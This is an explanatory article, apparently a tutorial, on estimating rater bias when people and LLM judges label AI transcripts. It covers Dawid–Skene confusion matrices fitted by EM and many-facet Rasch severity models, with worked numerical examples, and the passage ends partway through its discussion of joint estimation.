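# Estimating rater bias in judgements of AI transcripts: Dawid–Skene confusion matrices and many-facet Rasch models

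## Raters, transcripts and the need for an error model

Rater bias is the part of a judgement that comes from the rater's own habits and would recur if the same rater judged the same item again. Statisticians have studied it for decades in medicine, where doctors disagree about the same patient, and in educational testing, where examiners disagree about the same essay. It matters for AI because much of what developers know about a system comes from *raters*, who read a *transcript* (the record of one conversation or agent run) and label it. A rater may be a crowd worker, an expert or another language model, which is called an *LLM judge* in this role.

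The label depends on the rater as well as on the transcript. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four LLM judges records of agents at work and a written safety policy, then replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts on the same records flipped. Many of those flips are appropriate, since a more lenient policy should pass more records. But rewrites that human annotators had certified as equivalent in meaning also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes caused by rerunning the judge.

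Dawid–Skene models, which came from medical statistics, and many-facet Rasch models, which came from testing, are statistical models designed to separate the system's behaviour from the raters' habits. A small invented example shows the need for them.

### One system and three raters

Suppose a company runs one AI system in two *contexts*, customer support and coding. Raters A, B and C read its transcripts. For each one, they record whether the system broke an instruction (yes or no) and score how well it followed the instruction (0 if it broke it, 1 if it partly followed it, 2 if it followed it).

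The yes/no answers are *categorical* labels, which sort transcripts into classes. The three-step answers are *ordinal* labels, which have an order but no fixed distance between steps. Going from 0 to 1 may take a much bigger improvement than going from 1 to 2. Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that averaging such scores assumes equal steps, which evidence rarely supports.

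Let the truth be that the system behaves equally well in both contexts and breaks an instruction in 20% of transcripts. That share is the *prevalence* of the class "broke". The raters have these habits:

| Rater | Answers "yes" when the system broke the instruction | Answers "yes" when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 5% |
| C | 60% | 10% |

Rater A is severe. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to give lower categories than other raters give to the same transcript, and here "yes, it broke the instruction" is the lower category. A is also the best programmer of the three, so the company sends A most of the coding work. One rater reads each transcript.

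| Rater | Coding transcripts | Marked "yes" | Support transcripts | Marked "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 360 | 1,000 | 240 |

The raw averages give failure rates of 36% in coding and 24% in support. Both figures are too high, and the gap between them comes entirely from which raters read which transcripts.

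The averages don't reveal this. An analyst who breaks the counts down by rater will see that A answers "yes" 40% of the time in both contexts, while B and C do so 20% of the time, and may suspect that A is too severe. But the counts would be exactly the same if no rater ever erred and the company sent A worse transcripts, 40% of which really did contain a broken instruction. In that case, the system does fail in 36% of coding transcripts. Random assignment within each context would rule this out, because chance would give all three raters much the same mix. If a team instead sends the hard cases to its most experienced rater, the two explanations can't be distinguished, even with a million more labels collected in the same way. Statisticians call a parameter *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value, so A's error rates are not identifiable in this design.

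The remedy is *overlap*, meaning transcripts that more than one rater labels. If A and B read the same 1,000 transcripts and A answers "yes" to about 400 and B to about 200, the transcripts cannot explain the difference, but we still don't know which rater is nearer the truth. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, work out how many raters are needed by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent proportions in the data. With a yes/no label and R raters, there are 2R + 1 unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater plus the prevalence. If every rater reads every transcript, the data supply 2^R − 1 independent proportions. Two raters give five unknowns but only three proportions. Three raters give seven unknowns and seven proportions, so the error rates can be estimated, provided that the raters do better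 than guessing.

The count depends on *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth about a transcript is fixed, one rater's errors don't help predict another's. B misses 20% of broken instructions and C misses 40%, so under conditional independence they both miss the same 8%. If the violations are in long tool outputs that both raters skip, they will miss many of the same ones, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

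A company could also check its raters against *gold transcripts*, whose correct labels come from a source it trusts more than the raters. The company needs some justification for that trust. Walter and Irwig describe the temptation to treat a senior clinician as error-free, but doing so biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined expert ratings of classroom teaching and found that standard metrics can mask the quality of both the labels and the models under test when the labels are poor.

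Something like the invented case has turned up in real evaluations. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 people on news summaries by 19 summarisers, including human writers. T5 had the highest raw average among the automatic systems. After an adjustment for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters of one of those two models had been unusually harsh. The new ranking is suggestive but not settled, because it depends on how comparable the zero points of 19 separate scales are. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the adjustment model to each summariser separately because a joint version could not be estimated, and they call the work a proof of concept.

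### What agreement statistics miss

The usual safeguard is to have two or more raters label a common sample, compute a statistic and carry on if it is high. Thomas Eckes, in his chapter on Rasch measurement in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), sorts these statistics into two groups. Consensus indices, such as percentage agreement, measure how often raters give the same label, while consistency indices, such as a correlation, measure how similarly they rank the items.

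A correlation ignores any constant difference between raters. Suppose B scores five transcripts 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 on the three-step question and A scores the same five 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Their correlation is 1 but they never agree, and B's scores give the system an average of 1.6 while A's give it 0.6. Eckes found a less extreme case among trained examiners of German. Raters 13 and 03 gave the same level to only 24% of the 21 essays they shared, though their scores correlated at .66. Rater 03 gave the higher level in all 16 disagreements.

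LLM judges show the same thing on a larger scale. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve of them score the same 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school examination, from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it, a difference hidden by their similar correlations with the human scores (.47 to .56). In a second set of essays, two trained people differed on average by about 1% of the scale, while the extremes of eleven LLM judges differed by 15–33%. A range across eleven judges is not directly comparable with the gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times that of the humans. Asking a judge to score an essay again does not help, since repeated scores settle around the same biased number. Changing the judge can make matters worse. When a newer version of one model replaced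 the older one, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points, which on a dashboard would look like a decline in the students' performance.

A constant difference between raters lowers a consensus index, but the index does not show which rater the difference comes from. Raters can also agree and be wrong. Suppose A, B and C all read the same 1,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain a broken instruction, and their errors are conditionally independent. A is the only rater who catches every violation, and C misses two in five. B and C agree on 800 transcripts, A and B on 740, and A and C on 680, so B and C look like the reliable pair even though their 800 agreements include 16 violations that both missed. In the extreme case, as Passonneau and Carpenter note in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question agree 100% of the time.

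Many evaluators prefer a statistic that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by handing out labels at random at their usual rates, and divides by the most that this difference could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa also changes with prevalence even when raters' error rates stay the same, as Walter and Irwig describe. If two raters are each right 90% of the time on both classes, their kappa is .64 when half the transcripts contain a violation but about .25 when 5% do. This problem is common in safety work, where violations are often rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases where LLM judges had high raw agreement but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero, and concludes that raw agreement overstates consistency. That warning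 is fair, but quite accurate judges can also produce a low coefficient when one class dominates, and an evaluator cannot tell from the coefficient alone whether this has happened.

Simpler methods can be enough for some comparisons. If each of the three raters read a randomly chosen third of the transcripts in each context, A's severity would inflate both failure rates equally, to about 27%, and the false gap between coding and support would vanish. The rates would still be too high, and a real gap of ten points would shrink to under seven, but its direction would be correct. Severity also matters less for some decisions. Sunkavalli ran a preregistered test of whether correcting for severity would reorder a ranking of the judges by their agreement with humans, and found no reordering larger than chance could produce. Absolute claims (such as "the system fails in 36% of coding transcripts")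 and comparisons across unbalanced groups of raters do need an error model.

### Hidden classes and a hidden scale

Both families of model start from a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that the analyst infers from the labels, but they differ in the kind of variable they assume.

A Dawid–Skene model assumes that each transcript belongs to one true but hidden class, and that each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table giving, for each true class, the probability that the rater reports each label. The percentages listed above for A, B and C are confusion matrices with the "no" answers left out. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate such tables from patient records even when nobody knows the patient's true state. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the same model to LLM judges, fitting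 one confusion matrix per judge to yes/no verdicts.

A many-facet Rasch model places each transcript's quality and each rater's severity on the same hidden scale. The manual for the Facets software, Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, treats each rater as an independent expert with a specific amount of severity, and these amounts combine by addition. The unit is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a transcript a 1 or a 2. The transcript is then at the *threshold* between those two categories. For a rater one logit more severe, the odds of a 2 against a 1 fall from even to about 0.37, so when this rater gives the transcript either a 1 or a 2, the rating is a 2 about 27% of the time.

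An evaluator who estimates thresholds can check whether they fall in order, which agreement statistics do not show. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer a hate-speech questionnaire about social media comments. The models agreed well on the item about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected coefficient) of .758. But the thresholds between the item's five answers were out of order, so successive answers did not correspond to steadily higher positions on the scale.

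B and C both answer "yes" to 20% of transcripts, so a Rasch model fitted to their ratings of the same transcripts would give them the same severity, and C's extra mistakes would appear only as poor fit. The Dawid–Skene model distinguishes them by giving each rater a confusion matrix, which shows that C misses more violations than B and also raises more false alarms. But confusion matrices need more data. On the three-step question, each rater's matrix has six free parameters, while the basic Rasch model has one severity per rater and a set of thresholds that all raters share. The basic Dawid–Skene model also doesn't use the order of the scores 0, 1 and 2, and it treats a flagrant violation and a borderline one as equally easy to spot.

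## Dawid–Skene: estimating a table of errors for each rater

Dawid and Skene tried out their model on the judgements of five anaesthetists, who read standard forms about 45 patients and put each patient in one of four classes of fitness for surgery. The first anaesthetist rated each patient three times, several weeks apart, and the other four did so once, which gives seven ratings per patient.

G-Node, a research data host, has a copy of the ratings and the class the fitted model assigned to each patient. All seven ratings agree for only 16 patients. The model put 18 patients in class 1, 19 in class 2, 5 in class 3 and 3 in class 4. A simple vote would give mostly the same result, but the model differed from the majority on two patients and broke a tie on a third. For patient 2, five of the seven ratings were 3 and two were 4, yet the model assigned class 4.

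*Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), which Skene co-wrote, soon applied the method to a larger group. It used maximum likelihood to estimate the "true" fitness of 200 patients from the judgements of ten anaesthetists.

### From a hidden class to a set of labels

The model treats each label as the result of two random steps. A transcript first falls into a true class k with probability π_k, the prevalence of that class. Each rater who reads it then reports a label with a probability that depends only on the rater and the true class. We write θ_r(k, l) for the probability that rater r reports label l when the true class is k. These probabilities make up the rater's confusion matrix, whose rows each add up to 1.

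With a yes/no label, two numbers determine the matrix. The *detection rate* is the share of violations the rater reports, and the *clearance rate* is the share of clean transcripts the rater passes. In medicine, these are called a test's sensitivity and specificity.

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed labels, given some set of prevalences and matrices. For transcript i it is

P(labels on i) = Σ_k π_k × ∏_r θ_r(k, y_ir)

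y_ir is the label that rater r gave transcript i, and the product runs only over the raters who read that transcript. We don't know the true class, so we sum over every possible class k, weighting each by its prevalence. Multiplying these sums across all transcripts gives the likelihood of the whole dataset.

A rater who didn't read the transcript adds no factor to the product. Leaving the factor out is the same as summing over every label the rater might have given, because the probabilities of those labels add up to 1. The analyst therefore doesn't need to fill in missing labels or discard transcripts that some raters skipped.

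### Fitting the model

The difficulty is circular. If we knew the true classes, we could find each rater's error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable classes with Bayes' rule. Dawid and Skene used the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm, which starts with a rough guess at the classes and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Give each transcript the class that most of its raters chose, and calculate a first set of prevalences and matrices from these classes.
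2. Use the current prevalences and matrices to calculate the probability that each transcript belongs to each class (the E-step).
3. Use those probabilities as weights to count the labels again, and obtain new prevalences and matrices (the M-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round of the algorithm can lower the likelihood. Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure way" to the estimates, though it is quick on a modern computer. In a university lecture on the method, *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, Zhao (2026) says the algorithm typically takes 5 to 20 rounds, with most of the change in the first two or three.

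To see an E-step in numbers, suppose that 20% of transcripts contain a violation and that the current estimates for three raters are as follows. (The letters are those of the earlier example, but the rates are new.)

| Rater | Detection rate | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A and C report a violation in some transcript and B does not. For each possible class, we multiply its prevalence by the probability of each label:

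Violation: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0684

No violation: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.0304

The probability of a violation is 0.0684 / (0.0684 + 0.0304), or about 0.69.

The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds of a violation start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A's "yes" multiplies them by 9, because A says "yes" nine times as often to a violation as to a clean transcript. C says "yes" so freely that C's "yes" multiplies them by only 2.4. B misses many violations, so B's "no" multiplies them by 0.42. B's and C's labels happen to cancel exactly, leaving the same result as A's label alone.

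Now suppose only C read the transcript and reported a violation. The two products are 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the probability of a violation is about 0.37. The transcript is more likely to be clean, even though its only label is "violation".

The most probable class can also differ from the one most raters chose. If B and C report a violation and A does not, the probability of a violation is 0.44. Passonneau and Carpenter give a more extreme example, in which two of three raters choose a class whose probability is 0.11.

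The M-step then treats these probabilities as fractions of a transcript. Take five transcripts, with the violation probabilities that the rates above imply:

| Transcript | A | B | C | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | 0.69 |
| 2 | not read | not read | yes | 0.37 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 0.44 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.03 |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0.00 |

Transcript 1 counts as 0.69 of a violation and 0.31 of a clean transcript. The violation probabilities for the five transcripts add up to 1.53, so the new prevalence is 1.53 / 5, or about 0.31.

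A read transcripts 1, 3, 4 and 5, whose probabilities of being violations add up to 1.16. A said "yes" only to the first, which has a probability of 0.69, so A's new detection rate is 0.69 divided by 1.16, or about 0.60. The four transcripts' probabilities of being clean add up to 2.84. The three to which A said "no" account for 2.53 of that, so A's new clearance rate is 0.89. C read all five transcripts and said "no" only to the last, so C's detection rate rises to almost 1 and clearance rate falls to 0.29.

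The changes are this big because five transcripts are too few to give reliable estimates. With several thousand transcripts and starting values near the truth, the new rates would hardly differ from the old ones. The next E-step uses the new numbers, and the two steps repeat.

### Bias and carelessness in the matrix

A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a biased rater from a careless one. Suppose again that 20% of transcripts contain a violation. A severe rater who catches every violation but also flags a quarter of the clean transcripts is right 80% of the time. So is a rater who answers "no" to everything without reading. But a "no" from the severe rater rules out a violation, while a "no" from the careless rater leaves the chance of one at 20%.

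In the confusion matrix, the rater who doesn't read has two identical rows, so the probability of each label is the same whatever the true class. In the E-step, that rater's label multiplies the probability of every class by the same number, so it has no effect on the result. Passonneau and Carpenter call these raters spammers. They also point out that a biased rater may have low accuracy and agree poorly with others but still provide a lot of information, because the model can correct for a bias it has estimated.

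Random carelessness causes errors in both directions. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the transcripts and judges the rest correctly has a detection rate and a clearance rate of 0.9, like A above. Bias causes errors mostly in one direction, as with B, who is lenient, and C, who is severe.

The anaesthetists' data contain both patterns. The second anaesthetist put six of the 19 class 2 patients in class 3 and only one in class 1, and also put three of the 18 class 1 patients in class 2. This suggests a consistent lean towards the higher-numbered classes. The fifth anaesthetist put two of the class 2 patients in class 3 and three in class 1, which looks more like random error. These counts are small, and they compare the raters with classes that the model inferred.

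*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes a clearer case in a larger dataset. Five dentists looked for decay in dental X-rays. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy, and only the fifth dentist reported decay in another 789. According to the fitted model, the first four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth but missed a good deal of decay, while the fifth was much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones.

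With more than two classes, the matrix also shows which wrong classes a rater tends to choose. Pullin and colleagues fitted a restricted version to the anaesthetists' ratings, in which each rater's errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. The full matrices better predicted ratings of patients left out of the fit, by 11.7 points of log predictive density, with a standard error of 3.2. One would expect this on an ordered scale, where most errors land in a neighbouring class. (The article states that the restricted version is slightly preferred, but its figures show the reverse.)

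The matrix doesn't show why a rater errs. Suppose a rater marks the longest 40% of transcripts "no" without reading them and judges the rest correctly. If violations are as common in the long transcripts as in the others, this rater has a detection rate of 0.6 and a clearance rate of 1. A rater who reads everything but has a lenient idea of what counts as a violation could have the same rates. The first rater needs more time and the second needs clearer instructions, but an evaluator can only tell which is which by looking at the transcripts.

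### Swapped classes and false peaks

The likelihood stays the same if we exchange the names of the two classes and swap the rows of every matrix, so a fit can return results with the classes reversed. In the worked example, the swapped version has a prevalence of 80%, and the detection and clearance rates are both 0.10 for A, 0.05 and 0.40 for B, and 0.40 and 0.05 for C. Collecting more labels cannot show which version is right. With three classes there are six equivalent versions, and with four there are 24.

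The assumption that raters mostly do better than chance rules out the mirror image. Starting from majority vote builds this assumption into the algorithm, since the first matrices will then have most of their weight on correct labels. But the assumption can be false. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many raters give deliberately wrong answers, although they found no sign of such raters in their own data. The same problem can arise without deliberate errors if most LLM judges misread a rule in the same way, because the "violation" category in the fitted model will then reflect their misreading.

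A second problem is that EM can converge to a local maximum of the likelihood instead of the highest one. If each rater's table starts with identical rows, EM stops after one round without making progress, because the E-step gives every transcript the same class probabilities and the M-step returns identical rows again. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points, compare the final likelihoods and check that the best runs agree.

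The likelihood sometimes has no single peak. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, had two language models sort 35,361 code comments into six types of task, then combined the labels with Dawid–Skene. Two raters and six classes give 65 unknowns, but the table of their joint labels supplies only 35 independent proportions. Many different sets of error rates fit such data equally well, and which one the software reports depends on the starting point or the prior. Where the two models disagreed, the data therefore support the merged label less than the use of Dawid–Skene suggests.

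### Priors and pooling

Pullin and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood tends to produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a rater has read five transcripts with violations and reported a violation in each. The rater's estimated detection rate is then 1, so any transcript the rater passes gets a violation probability of exactly 0, whatever the other raters say.

A similar effect explains why the 1979 fit put patient 2 in class 4 although most of the ratings were 3. The second and fifth anaesthetists both gave this patient a 4. Neither gave a 4 to any patient the model put in class 3, so counting from the final classes gives each of them zero probability of rating a class 3 patient as 4. Patient 2 therefore cannot belong to class 3, even if all the other raters gave a 3.

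Bayesian versions avoid this by adding a *prior*, which describes what values are plausible before anyone looks at the labels. The prior for each row of a confusion matrix is usually a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1. It acts roughly like extra labels added to the count. The default in Pullin and colleagues' software is equivalent to eight extra labels per row, 60% of them correct.

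For the rater who caught five violations out of five, this prior adds 4.8 correct labels and 3.2 wrong ones, so the average estimate becomes 9.8 / 13, or 0.75. Another common prior, from the user guide of the statistical language Stan, adds five correct labels and one wrong one when there are two classes, which gives 10 / 11, or 0.91. If the rater had caught 500 out of 500, both priors would give a rate above 0.99. These figures are approximate because they treat the true classes as known, but they show that the choice of prior matters a lot when a row has few labels. In safety work, the row with the fewest labels is usually the one for violations, which people care about most.

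Pullin and colleagues fitted the Bayesian version to the anaesthetists' ratings, and it gives patient 2 a 98% probability of being in class 3. Its most probable class differs from that of the original 1979 fit for four of the 45 patients. All four are among the eight patients that the original fit put in classes 3 and 4. The true classes are unknown, so nobody can say which version is right. An evaluator who relies on a rare class should at least check whether the answer changes under a different prior.

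The Bayesian fit also shows how uncertain the rates are. Pullin and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws thousands of plausible sets of parameter values. For the first anaesthetist, the probability of putting a class 1 patient in class 1 averages 0.86, with a 90% interval from 0.79 to 0.93. A fit that reports only the best single set of values tends to understate this uncertainty. But sampling brings back the problem of swapped classes. If the classes are swapped in some draws and not in others, averaging the draws gives rates that match neither version. NumPyro's *Bayesian Models of Annotation*, a code example that uses the same 1979 data, notes that it does not correct for this.

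With a fixed prior, the analyst must decide in advance how good the raters are. *Partial pooling* estimates this from their labels instead. It assumes that raters' error rates vary around a group average, and estimates that average and the spread along with the rest of the model. A rater with thousands of labels gets an estimate based almost entirely on their own labels, while the estimate for a rater with ten is pulled towards the average. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, place partial pooling between sharing one matrix across all raters and estimating each rater's matrix separately.

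One of the datasets used by Paun and colleagues shows why pooling is needed. In an online game called Phrase Detectives, 294 players sorted phrases into four classes. Players labelled a mean of 147 phrases each, but the median was only 13. A four-class matrix has 12 free parameters, so half of the players supplied about one label or less per parameter. Paun and colleagues found that models that treated raters separately generally did better than models that didn't, but could overfit without pooling.

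Partial pooling assumes that the raters belong to one population, which is doubtful when six people and two LLM judges label the same transcripts. Pulling an LLM judge's error rates towards the human average could hide the difference that the evaluator wants to find. It may be better to pool the people and the LLM judges separately, though two or three judges provide little information about how widely judges vary.

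### From class probabilities to a failure rate

A developer usually cares more about the share of the system's transcripts that contain a violation than about the verdict on each one. The estimate of that share is the average of the transcripts' violation probabilities, which was 31% in the five-transcript example.

We should estimate the violation rate by averaging the transcripts' violation probabilities, not by assigning each transcript its more probable class and counting. Suppose that C alone reads 1,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain a violation. C will report violations in about 510. Each of these has a violation probability of 0.37, and each of the other 490 has a probability of 0.02. Both probabilities are below 0.5, so assigning each transcript its more probable class gives no violations. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct rate of 20%.

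The same idea can produce a score from three grades instead of two classes. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) fits Dawid–Skene matrices to human ratings of AI outputs, gives each grade a value (such as 0, 0.5 and 1) and weights the values by the class probabilities. A system's score is the average over its outputs. *STABLEVAL* contrasts this with using Dawid–Skene to pick one label per item, but both use the same model and EM algorithm.

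The average is right only for the whole set of transcripts that shares a prevalence. Suppose the true violation rates are 30% in coding and 10% in support, with equally many transcripts from each, and C alone reads them all. If the model uses a single prevalence of 20%, the averages come out at about 22% for coding and 18% for support. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4 because one label from C is weak evidence, which leaves each transcript's probability close to the shared prevalence.

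Bonagiri and colleagues estimate one set of prevalences for all the systems they compare, so their scores must have some of this shrinkage. It fades as each output gets more labels from good raters. Giving each system or context its own prevalence addresses the problem directly. Carpenter (2011), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, did this for search topics, using partial pooling so that estimates for topics with few documents could draw on data from the rest. Carpenter's model also accepts items whose true class is known. For a gold transcript, the analyst fixes the class probability at 0 or 1 and runs the M-step as usual.

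A failure rate should also have a margin of error. Bonagiri and colleagues resample each system's outputs 1,000 times and recompute the score. Their published algorithm doesn't refit the confusion matrices each time, so the interval includes the uncertainty from sampling outputs but not from estimating the raters' errors. Refitting the model on every resample, or using a full Bayesian fit, would include both.

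### The assumptions

**The model assumes each transcript has one true class.** It estimates that class even when reasonable people disagree about what counts as a violation, and so treats one side of the disagreement as being in error. The estimated classes are whatever division of the transcripts best accounts for the labels, so they may not match the policy the raters were supposed to apply.

**Each rater's error rates stay fixed.** The original data give some reason to doubt this assumption. In the second of three sessions, the first anaesthetist gave seven patients a higher-numbered class than in both other sessions, and gave no patient a lower-numbered class than in both. This looks like a temporary shift in standards, which a single matrix would average out. An LLM judge's error rates can also shift when the provider updates the model. Zhao suggests treating each combination of model,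 prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as a separate rater. Each version of a model could also be treated as a separate rater, though this would leave fewer labels for estimating each matrix.

Dawid–Skene assumes that all transcripts in a class are equally difficult. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) drops this assumption by adding effects for individual items.

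**Raters err independently once the class is fixed.** The likelihood multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is valid only under this assumption. If an evaluator runs C three times on the same transcript, gets "yes" each time and enters the answers as three independent labels, the violation probability rises from 0.37 to 0.77. If C is a language model that repeats its mistakes, the extra runs add almost no information and the correct figure is still close to 0.37. The anaesthetists' data have the same weakness. The first anaesthetist put patient 12 in class 2 all three times, while the other four chose 3, 3, 4 and 3, and the model counts this as three votes against four.

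**The model assumes that who reads a transcript doesn't depend on its hidden class, beyond what the recorded labels show.** The likelihood has no term for assignment, so it treats the choice of raters as uninformative. Sending a transcript to a third rater because the first two disagreed is consistent with this assumption, since their labels are in the data. But suppose that an unrecorded filter sends suspicious transcripts to C alone, and that half of them contain a violation. When C reports a violation, the model still starts from the general prevalence of 20% and gives a probability of 0.37, when the correct probability is 0.70. Recording the filter's decision and giving the flagged transcripts their own prevalence would solve the problem in principle, if the data contain enough overlap to estimate that prevalence.

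## The many-facet Rasch model: estimating each rater's severity

The basic many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single number, their severity, instead of the table of error rates in a Dawid–Skene model. In 1890, F. Y. Edgeworth found that examiners' leniency varied about half as much as candidates' ability, according to the Facets manual from Winsteps. In 1960, Georg Rasch published a model for tests with right and wrong answers, in which the odds of success depend on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. *Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (Linacre, 1989) extended this approach to more than two influences on a score, such as the severity of a judge. Each kind of influence is a *facet*, so when raters score transcripts against several criteria, the facets are transcripts, raters and criteria.

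### From quality and severity to a score

Suppose rater r scores transcript i on criterion c, using the scores 0, 1 and 2. For each pair of neighbouring scores, the model gives the odds of the higher score k against the one below it:

ln [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = q_i − d_c − s_r − t_k

Here q_i is the transcript's quality, d_c is the criterion's difficulty (how hard it is to get a high score on it), s_r is the rater's severity and t_k is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k, all in logits. Because the model only adds and subtracts these terms, making the rater one logit more severe has the same effect on the score as making the transcript one logit worse.

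Take a transcript of quality 0.5, a criterion of difficulty 0 and thresholds of −1 and +1. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of a 1 against a 0 are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the log-odds of a 2 against a 1 are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. To turn these into probabilities, we give score 0 a weight of 1, score 1 a weight of e^1.5 = 4.48 and score 2 a weight of e^(1.5 − 0.5) = 2.72, then divide each weight by their total. The same steps for a rater of severity 1 give the second row:

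| Rater's severity | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.79 |

The more severe rater scores 0.42 points lower on average. On a much better transcript, of quality 3, the expected scores are 1.88 and 1.71, so the same difference in severity lowers the expected score by only 0.17 points. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a severe rater by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

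### Estimating severity without knowing quality

If two raters read the same transcripts, we can estimate each rater's severity without first knowing the transcripts' quality.

Suppose A and B each pass or fail the same transcripts. There is only one threshold, which we can set to 0, so the odds that a rater passes a transcript are e^(q − s). Write p_A and p_B for the two raters' chances of passing it. The chance that only A passes it is p_A(1 − p_B), and the chance that only B does is p_B(1 − p_A). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the two raters' odds:

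P(only A passes) / P(only B passes) = e^(q − s_A) / e^(q − s_B) = e^(s_B − s_A)

The quality q cancels out. If A passes 40 transcripts that B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails, the ratio is 4, so B is more severe than A by ln 4, or 1.39 logits.

We can check this on two kinds of transcript. With that difference in severity, A might pass 67% of mediocre transcripts and B 33%. A alone then passes 44% of them, and B alone passes 11%. On better transcripts, A might pass 94% and B 79%, so A alone passes 20% and B alone passes 5%. The ratio of A-only to B-only passes is 4 in both cases.

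Transcripts that both raters pass, or both fail, don't affect the estimate, however many there are. In the example, the estimate depends only on the 50 disagreements, and its standard error is √(1/40 + 1/10), or 0.35 logits. A 95% interval for the difference in severity runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 logits.

Test designers use the same calculation to compare questions. *model control ala choppin* (2014) calls the log of the ratio of the two counts a simple, direct estimate of the difference in difficulty between two questions, and notes that combining all pairs of questions is more reliable. *Paired Comparisons with Standard Rasch Software* applies the formula to chess players, using wins instead of passes.

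The calculation assumes that the two raters' errors are independent given a transcript's quality, and that the difference in their severity is the same for every transcript. It also requires that both raters have read some of the same transcripts, or at least that a chain of shared transcripts connects them through other raters.

### Where the scale has its zero

If we add 1 to every quality and every severity, all the log-odds stay the same, so the labels don't determine where zero is and analysts have to choose it. In his analysis of the German essays for the Council of Europe, Eckes sets the raters' average severity and the criteria's average difficulty to zero, makes the thresholds add up to zero, and puts no such constraint on the essays' quality.

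Severity is then relative to the group of raters. If every rater became one logit more lenient, the estimated severities would not change, and every transcript would seem one logit better. Eckes suggests using benchmark ratings when an analyst suspects that the whole group is too harsh or lenient. Gold transcripts can serve the same purpose.

An analyst can also take the zero of the severity scale from another group of raters. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values they had estimated from human raters, then estimated each language model's severity on that scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instead fits the equation separately to human and LLM raters of summaries. The two fits have unrelated zeros, so a severity of 0.5 in one may not mean the same as 0.5 in the other.

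### Three ways to fit the model

*Joint estimation* treats every quality, difficulty, severity and threshold as an unknown number and searches for the values that make the labels most probable. According to Winsteps' *Estimation considerations*, Facets starts from reasonable values, updates each parameter as though the others were known, and repeats until no value changes by more than a set limit. At that point, the total of each rater's scores equals the total predicted by the model. As with Dawid–Skene, the analyst doesn't need to fill in missing labels.

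Joint estimation exaggerates differences in severity between raters when each transcript has few labels. With two raters and a pass/fail label, it doubles them, so in the example above it would report 2.77 logits instead of 1.39. When A and B disagree about a transcript, the best-fitting quality is midway between their severities. A passed 40 of the 50 disputed transcripts, so the fit puts A's severity ln 4 below this midpoint and B's ln 4 above it.

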